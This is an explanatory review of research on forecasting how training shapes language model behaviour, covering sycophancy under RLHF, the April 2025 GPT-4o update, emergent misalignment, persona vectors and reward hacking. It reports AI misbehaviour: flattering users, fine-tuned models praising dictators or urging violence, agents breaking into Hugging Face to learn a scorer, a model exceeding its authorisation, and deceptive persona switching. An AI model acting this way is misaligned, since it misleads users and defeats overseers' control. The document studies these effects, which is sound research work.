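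Optimisation also had mixed effects. In one test, users attributed famous poems to the wrong poets. When the researchers used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated the users' mistakes less often as the number of candidates grew. But during reinforcement learning against the same preference model, Claude 2 repeated them more often. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so the reward alone didn't determine whether the mistakes became more or less common. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which means that earlier stages of training contributed.

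Shapira and colleagues tried to predict, for each prompt, whether optimising for reward would make agreement with the user more or less common. They took factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the others it made agreement less common. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. The prediction could still have failed, because they sorted the prompts by average scores for another model's responses, whereas best-of-n depends on the highest scores.

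A version of the model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than its starting model did, even though most prompts favoured correction. The share of prompts that favour agreement is therefore not enough to predict the overall change.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent analysis of preference data, found a weaker bias than the simple account suggests. It graded how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with the user and recorded whether the user's claim was valid.

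| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less" | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

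Part of the preference for agreement is harmless, because the gap is often large where the user is right. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap differs across the three datasets. It is large in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters who write the prompts reward agreement more, because they share the prompts' misconceptions. But the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics.

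Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that models learn flattery from annotators who generally prefer it. But even a weak preference can have a strong effect if the optimisation is strong enough. They examined the labels without training models on them, so the gaps don't show how much sycophancy each dataset would cause.

In the researchers' training experiments, an AI judge graded answers using rubrics written by Claude Opus. The rubrics rewarded values such as supportiveness or social harmony and didn't mention sycophancy. But the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", so anyone who read it could have predicted that it would encourage sycophancy. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 others that rewarded the opposite values.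 After 1,000 steps, each of the original rubrics had produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite.

The average difference was only 3 percentage points (39.9% compared with 36.9%), and the researchers had picked the 20 values because a judge was likely to favour sycophancy under them. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Someone reading the grader's instructions could therefore reliably predict the direction of the effect when the instructions clearly favoured agreement, but could tell little about its size.

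Rates of sycophancy also vary widely between finished models. On 3,298 messages written to invite sycophancy, 14 models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. Adding a description of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Rates differ between tests too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which seven model families accepted a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Since nearly all assistants have learned from human or AI preferences, knowing that a model has been through RLHF is little help in predicting how often it will wrongly agree.

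### Longer answers and less variety

Annotators also tend to prefer longer answers. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement that developers had attributed to RLHF, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of it. Anyone who had counted how often annotators preferred the longer answer could have predicted the increase in length, but the 2023 study came after models had already become wordy. Length also has no natural ceiling, whereas a model can agree with users at most 100% of the time.

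RLHF also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base models and their RLHF-trained versions. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF models' answers. Many of these answers followed the same outline and contained identical sentences in the same order. The base models' answers had much less in common, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall.

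The formula for the optimum predicts part of this, because it moves probability towards high-reward answers. But it preserves the proportions among answers with equal reward. If a model starts by giving three equally rewarded jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the optimum should keep that ratio.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues proposed that the missing ingredient is a preference for typical text. Between two answers of similar quality, people tend to choose the one that reads more familiarly, and a base model gives familiar text a higher probability. Suppose the learned reward therefore contains an extra term, α ln p₀(A), where p₀(A) is the starting probability of answer A. Putting this into the formula gives

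p*(A) ∝ p₀(A)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R(A)/β)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent on p₀ is 3. The three jokes then have probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 5%, although no annotator thinks the first is better than the others. As with sycophancy, a small β turns a slight bias into a strong one.

Zhang and colleagues found a preference for typical text in existing comparison data, which supports their account. But researchers had noticed the loss of variety years earlier, so this account too explains the effect after the fact rather than predicting it. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland derived is a rival explanation, because it can concentrate probability on the most likely tokens even when annotators have no bias. Comparisons in which typical and unusual answers win equally often would distinguish the two. Squeezing should still reduce variety there, but Zhang and colleagues' account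 gives no reason to expect a loss, because the preference for typical text would be absent.

### Worse prediction of ordinary text

RLHF models are also worse than their base models at predicting text. Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 and OLMo base models and their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and news. The RLHF versions had a higher loss on all nine.

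One could have predicted this from the formula for the optimum. On a passage A, RLHF changes the loss by ln Z − R(A)/β, where Z is the starting model's average of exp(R/β). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so ln Z is at least the average of R/β. The average loss on text that the starting model would write therefore cannot fall. A good base model's text resembles its training text, so the loss on the training text should usually rise too.

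This argument does not cover two of the findings. The RLHF models were also worse at predicting conversations with assistants, the kind of text their training was supposed to favour. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each collection, so the lost skill was not easy to recover.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to make its own text predictable to write a long, coherent answer, and that this conflicts with predicting text written by others. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models they measured gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. The explanation fits these figures, but they offered it after making the comparison, and they leave open whether better training methods could avoid the loss in predicting other text.

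### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of the information needed to forecast a rise in sycophancy when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

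OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several candidate improvements to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One was an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

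A small change in the weights of two rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.14 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.02, so training starts to encourage it. A forecaster who knows that users like flattery also needs to know the size and weight of every competing reward.

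OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it hadn't told the testers to look for it, and its pre-release checks didn't test for it. It released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

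The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured whether users approved of the model's answers and the new reward had trained the model to win that approval. The expert testers applied a different standard, which may be why they noticed something. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

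### Forecasts registered in advance

Researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing the behaviour. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, instead wrote down forecasts for models they had not yet tested. They study emotional support conversations and focus mainly on advice restraint, which means listening without offering solutions when the user only wants to be heard. AI judges score this from 1 to 10.

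Huang and colleagues found that the score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine qualities they measured fell by only 0.32. An instruction to listen and not advise raised GPT-5's score by 3.46, so the model could still show restraint. With two other AI judges, the gain was less than half as large but still clear. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning for helpfulness rewards advice too strongly.

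On 25 May 2026 they registered 11 forecasts, most of them based on this idea, and set a threshold at which each would count as wrong. They expected Claude Opus 4.8 to score between 6.8 and 8.2 for advice restraint, and the forecast would count as wrong if the score was above 8.5 or below 6.5. They expected GPT-5.5 to score between 5.5 and 7.5, and that forecast would count as wrong if the score was above 7.5. They also predicted that scores for qualities that helpfulness training doesn't target, such as safety, would hold steady.

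Some of the forecasts are hard for outsiders to refute. One forecast for OpenAI's models gives a range of 5.0 to 7.0 if the company continues its present training and 7.5 to 9.0 if it trains explicitly against sycophancy. Developers seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which range applies. The registration was also internal, so no third party can confirm the date or the wording.

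The early signs are unfavourable. In their forecast for Opus 4.8, Huang and colleagues assumed that restraint had fallen between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but corrected data later showed a gain of 0.30. Two of their other forecasts were for declines in the GLM and DeepSeek families, but the paper's measurements of related models show increases of 1.66 from GLM-4.5-Air to GLM-5 and 0.30 from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Flash. These may not be exactly the pairs they meant. They promised to report all 11 outcomes in the paper's final version, due between August and October 2026, but results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't seem to be public yet.

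They had also registered ten earlier hypotheses, mostly about which qualities would improve with model size and at what point. Six failed, two held, one held in part and one still needs data. For example, they expected restraint to improve sharply between mid-sized models in several families, but it didn't in any of the four families they tested.

### Effects that developers found by testing

Two cases from 2026 involve agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

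This fits the idea that training on scored tasks makes models attend to whatever produces the score. But the idea would have fitted a theft of the answers equally well, and it didn't predict that hundreds of agents would act together against an outside company. An evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so any such tendency must have come from earlier training. A list of rewarded behaviours isn't enough to predict whether rewarding one kind of shortcut leads to wider misconduct, because that depends on how training generalises.

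In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI knew the model's architecture, training data and rewards in far more detail than any outside forecaster, but still learned of the problem from tests on the trained model. Public reports don't connect the behaviour to a particular reward, so it may not be a side effect of the kind discussed here. Unlike the GPT-4o update, this model failed a relevant test before it reached the public.

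## Predicting how fine-tuning generalises from traits of character

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might cheat only on those tests, or it might also start to lie about its work. Some researchers propose predicting which will happen by judging the model's character, as people do with one another. For example, a sensible employer who finds that an employee has forged receipts checks the employee's other paperwork too.

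### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author with a very large cast of characters. A network predicts the words of the people in its pretraining text better if it represents what they want and know. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write what David does next, a base model has to keep track of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know. Researchers use the term "persona" for a character that a model can simulate in this way.

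On this account, fine-tuning refines one persona, the Assistant, whose replies the model writes in conversations with users. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the fine-tuned model behaves. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the network itself, but think it reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. They credit the idea to Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both published versions of it in 2022, and to later work by Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes, nostalgebraist and others.

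The account yields a forecasting rule. Take a training prompt and its answer, ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the rule treats the training examples as evidence about who is speaking and applies Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | prompts, character)

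Suppose the fine-tuning examples are programs with hidden security flaws, and that careless programmers are initially 100 times as likely as malicious ones. If a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a careless one to write each flawed program, ten examples multiply the odds of malice by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The malicious programmer is then about ten times as likely as the careless one, so we would expect the Assistant to act maliciously even in conversations that don't mention programming.

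The rule relies on the next-token objective and on knowing which traits go together in the people and characters that the pretraining text describes. It doesn't use attention or layers. It predicts the direction in which behaviour will change, but not by how much. If the rule held strictly, thousands of examples would leave practically no doubt about the character, and the Assistant would behave maliciously all the time. Fine-tuned models don't do this, and Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict form somewhat too strong.

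### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to simple programming requests. The code in the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

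To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is the safer estimate because the researchers couldn't have picked those questions for their striking answers.

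In a control experiment, the training prompts presented the insecure code as being for a computer security course. The answers were nearly identical, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The rule correctly predicts the direction of both results, since someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program without mentioning it may well be hostile, while someone who writes insecure code for a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. But the rule doesn't predict the figures of 20% and 6%.

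Nobody seems to have published a forecast of emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues reported it. The ideas needed for one were available, since Andreas and janus had written about simulated characters three years earlier. But Marks and colleagues stated their rule a year after the result, which they describe as surprising. Registering the 48 questions in advance protected the measurement from biased selection, but it was not a forecast of the effect.

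### Harmless data, requested misbehaviour and cheating

The rule also applies to harmless training data. In another experiment from 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. A writer who uses those bird names is more likely than most to come from that period.

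In 2025, Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues described inoculation prompting, a training method that applies the rule. Developers who have to train on bad answers change the prompts to request the bad behaviour. If the prompts request insecure code, a model trained on the same insecure answers doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

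The learning rule suggests a simpler explanation. A model already gives insecure code a higher probability when the prompt asks for it, so its error on those examples is smaller. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, a smaller error produces a smaller update, so the model might stay well behaved because it has learned less. Nadaf's work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct provides some evidence against this. Nadaf calculated how much the first step of training would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to aligned ones. Adding text that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced this effect, while scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth as much influence. The difference remained when Nadaf compared only the directions of the steps. However, Nadaf didn't train the inoculated model to the end, so this evidence covers only the start of training.

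Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that after common interventions against emergent misalignment, a model can still give misaligned answers when the prompt contains certain triggers. Such a model passes the standard questions, so a developer who tests it only on ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, can also lead to misalignment elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found this. Taylor and colleagues used harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in a production setting. On the persona account, an assistant that games a test is probably dishonest in other ways. As a remedy, the account suggests telling the model during training that it may exploit the grader,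 so that exploiting it no longer indicates dishonesty.

### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. The main explanations each have trouble with at least one experiment.

| Explanation | Why a narrow lesson spreads | A result that is hard to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change of character | The examples imply something about who is speaking | Popular answers to chemistry questions also cause some misalignment |
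| By-product of optimisation | Weight changes that help with the narrow task also alter unrelated behaviour | Presenting nearly identical code as course material removes most of the effect |
| Loss of safety training | New training overwrites what earlier fine-tuning taught | Archaic bird names make the model answer as if in the nineteenth century |

The chemistry result comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, in which Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers that people had posted online. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The persona rule predicts the difference between the two sets, but not the misalignment from upvoted answers. A supporter of the rule could say that even a popular forum contributor is blunter or more reckless than a trained assistant, but this is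 a guess made after the result. Loss of safety training explains the misalignment more directly. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's alignment.

These explanations are compatible. Further training might undo some of the earlier safety training, while the content of the examples determines what replaces it. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than in a single field. This fits the persona account if the network already contains a generally harmful character, but the general solution could also be simpler for other reasons.

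### Blocking a persona during training

If fine-tuning shifts a model towards an existing character, researchers should be able to find that character inside the network. In 2025 Chen and colleagues identified "persona vectors", directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Adding a vector to the activity makes the model display the trait, and both prompts and training data can shift the activity along that vector. The "evil" vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to such material in pretraining text. Chen and colleagues proposed using the vectors to screen training data for examples likely to change a model's character.

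In the same year, Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. Marks and colleagues regard this as support for their account, but warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find them more often.

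Wang and colleagues found their feature by studying models that were already misaligned. Nadaf looked for the character before any such training, as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote answers under a neutral system prompt.
2. Nadaf ran each answer through the network twice more, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious.
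3. Because the words of the answer were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected only the description of the speaker.
4. From these differences Nadaf extracted four main directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, for each of four subjects: code, medicine, finance and sport.

The directions for the four subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Most of what they shared lay outside the writing-style directions, which Nadaf had extracted in the same way. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona directions from its internal activity throughout training. In a separate experiment, Nadaf left the activity alone and stopped the weight updates from moving along those directions.

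| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Activity experiment: none | 27.7% |
| Activity experiment: persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Activity experiment: random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Weight experiment: none | 26.7% |
| Weight experiment: persona directions blocked | 26.6% |

Removing the few persona directions that Nadaf had chosen before fine-tuning affected broad misalignment more than removing random ones did. There would be little reason to expect this if the misalignment were only an accidental by-product of optimisation. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the activity of the original model, without any fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers rose to 45.4% as they were added more strongly. This shows that structure already in the model was enough to produce the behaviour, though not that fine-tuning works in the same way.

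The weight experiment shows that knowing where a trait appears in the network's activity isn't enough to predict which weight changes will produce it. Training apparently produced the persona through weight changes in other directions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the activity experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and the weight experiment trained only two.

The drop to 0.0% is also less decisive than it looks, because the model failed to learn the narrow task of giving bad advice in the training subject. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice in one subject has nothing to generalise to others, whichever explanation is right. Nadaf concedes that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to play a bad character. When Nadaf instead removed the directions from a model that had already learned to give bad advice,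 misalignment fell by only about a third.

The two explanations also make opposite predictions about spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects. If the model infers a character, misalignment should rise, because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence about the adviser's character than bad advice in one. If misalignment is a by-product of learning each task, spreading the data should reduce it. Models trained on all four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on a single subject, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Nadaf's measure based on the probabilities of misaligned answers did show a small increase in misalignment when subjects were combined, but one of the two comparisons reversed when the measure also took account of aligned answers.

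Nadaf studied only one model, and it had already gone through instruction tuning. The persona directions might therefore come from that stage, whereas the persona selection model requires them to come from pretraining. The original control also failed in Nadaf's runs. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the course-material version. In the calculation for the first training step, insecure code pushed only about 7% harder towards misalignment than the course-material version, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. Much of the early movement therefore has nothing to do with bad intentions, and the persona account doesn't explain it.

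### Signs in the network before training

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can be used to predict which questions it will later answer badly. They gave Qwen models with 32 billion weights each question without an answer and recorded the resulting activity. They then fitted a statistical model relating this activity to the alignment scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the statistical model explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

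Some questions are therefore more likely than others to draw misaligned answers, and part of that difference exists before the harmful training. But fitting the statistical model required the fine-tuned LLM's scores on other questions, so a developer couldn't use it to forecast a new run. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. When they varied the learning-rate schedule, no run learned the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment. The training loss can help a developer judge how far misalignment has progressed, at least for a familiar dataset.

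Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activity in the direction associated with misaligned answers. Of the 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five by this measure for all three fine-tuned models.

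To test whether these heads affect behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

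The random heads came from the same layers, so the choice of heads mattered. The medical and financial models shared three of their top five heads, and all three were also in the sports model's top five. Someone who had studied only the first two models could therefore have predicted three of the sports model's top five heads. This is a modest forecast from a learned circuit, but it depends on the models having the same starting weights, and the replacement test used only nine prompts. The heads that remained after replacement still produced a fair amount of misalignment, especially in the medical model.

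### What a single rate hides

A forecast of character should identify which kinds of bad behaviour will increase, but most studies report only one rate of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets (104 combinations) and tested the resulting models on questions outside the training subject. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment.

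Each change is a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect a loss of ability, because the model also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

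The usual rate on Betley's eight questions closely followed the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it often did not show which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

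These profiles could provide a harder test of the persona rule. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful actions. A forecaster could describe the character implied by a new dataset, predict from it which behaviours will increase most, and then test the prediction. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rival explanations of emergent misalignment rest on different data, models and training methods, so researchers haven't yet been able to test them against one another.

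The architecture of Qwen3.8-27B may explain why it showed almost no effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which changed the attention matrices in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, because the other 48 move information between positions in a different way. They offer this as a possible explanation but haven't tested it. If it is right, a forecaster who considered only the character implied by the data would have missed the main reason for the result.

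### Whether the rule can be wrong

The persona rule can seem to explain whatever happens. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know it is insecure. If Betley's model had remained friendly, a supporter of the rule could have said that training had made the Assistant resemble a clumsy beginner. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a careless programmer is twice as likely as a malicious one to write each flawed program. After ten programs, the careless programmer is about 100,000 times as probable as the malicious one, which reverses the forecast. No one had published estimates of these probabilities before the experiment.

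One reply is that the training examples don't look like beginners' mistakes, because the programmer inserts flaws for no apparent reason. Programmers who haven't heard of the experiment could judge whether this is true. A researcher could also give a base model different descriptions of the programmer and measure how probable each description makes the training answers. The bird names are less ambiguous, since it is hard to think of a common sort of present-day character who would use archaic names.

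Predictions made in advance would answer the objection better. Marks and colleagues discuss a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train the model to say either that it doesn't know the prompt or that it can't reveal it. Both answers keep the secret, but only the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on the first to make the Assistant more willing to lie in other situations. A researcher could decide what difference would count against the rule, then train both versions and test their honesty on unrelated questions.

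Tice and colleagues tested a related idea in 2026 by adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining text and descriptions of well-behaved ones to another's. The first model's assistant behaved worse and the second's behaved better, as one would expect if the Assistant draws on characters in the text. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend writing stories about admirable AI systems for use in training.

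### Errors that no person would make

Language models also make mistakes that don't resemble those of any human character. Some that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and some have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, then answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Strings of apparent gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests, although no one would expect a person to become more cooperative on hearing them.

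Marks and colleagues reply that an author's limitations affect the characters. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the right figure. Similarly, the network may be simulating a competent Assistant but lack the ability to do it well. In the arithmetic example, they suggest that the network combined two inconsistent traits, helpfulness and a habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums. They think the gibberish triggers faults in the network that disrupt its simulation of the Assistant.

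Other mistakes are easier to explain if we think of the model as playing a character. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These details fit the people described in the pretraining text, while nothing in the architecture suggests them.

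The reply about limited ability is plausible, but it narrows what the rule can predict. The rule can indicate what the Assistant will try to do, but predicting where it will fail requires another account, such as McCoy and colleagues' account based on probability. The reply also protects the rule from refutation if supporters can treat every inhuman action as a bad performance. To avoid this, they would have to specify in advance which tasks the model can do and then look for inhuman behaviour on those.

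### After heavy reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has never learned to imitate a character. In 2017 Silver and colleagues trained networks from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without showing them human games. Any aims we attribute to those networks can't have come from a persona. Developers now train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which might also create aims that no character in the pretraining text had.

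Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that chooses among personas. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged could switch personas until one held the user's interest. The whole system would then pursue engagement although none of its personas had that goal.

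Such a mechanism could also produce deception without a dishonest character. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could normally simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, and Alice never has to answer. A forecaster who checked whether each persona was honest would find nothing wrong.

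One of two arguments for expecting personas to survive is that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. The evidence for this is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another by Donoway and colleagues in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

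The other argument is that gradient descent should adapt existing machinery more easily than it builds new machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. An existing persona fits the assistant's task well because assistants train almost entirely on dialogues, and developers mostly reward what a helpful and knowledgeable person might do. The argument would be weaker for a model trained to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, because no character in the pretraining text does anything similar.

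Tests of finished models don't settle whether the network has preferences apart from the Assistant's. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. They take this as evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its goals everywhere. In another test, they wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Asked to continue the text from just before the result, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% probability to the side of the coin that led to the harmless problem and 1% to the other. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. Fine-tuning had therefore affected the model's predictions of text outside the Assistant's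 lines. The Assistant's traits may be influencing that text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues report that the persona account did not seem to become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. This is an impression, and they give no count of successful and failed forecasts. The Assistant might also remain in control but change until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. It would then help little to ask what sort of character would give a certain answer, because the forecaster would have no other examples of that character to learn from. Text about earlier AI assistants might partly fill this gap, since later models are pretrained on it and it gives them a character to build on.

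## Whether complete knowledge of the mechanism would make higher-level models unnecessary

Persona accounts and scaling laws both leave out the individual weights, so they can look like stopgaps that people will discard once they fully understand the network. That view runs together three different claims:

- the weights and the input fix what the model does;
- someone who has the weights and the input could calculate what the model will do;
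- a person could forecast what the model will do without running it.

The weights and the input fix the probabilities of the next token. The text that a user sees also depends on random draws and on settings such as the temperature, which is why Lin separates the learned distribution from particular samples. If the draws, the settings and whatever the model's tools return are fixed, the text is fixed too, apart from the effects of small rounding differences between machines.

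Someone with complete knowledge of a model's mechanism, including its weights, could calculate its output, but only by doing the same calculation as the model. One token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. A person doing one operation a second would need about 500 years. A computer can do it in a fraction of a second by running the model. For a model that doesn't exist yet, someone would first have to calculate the weights by carrying out the training run.

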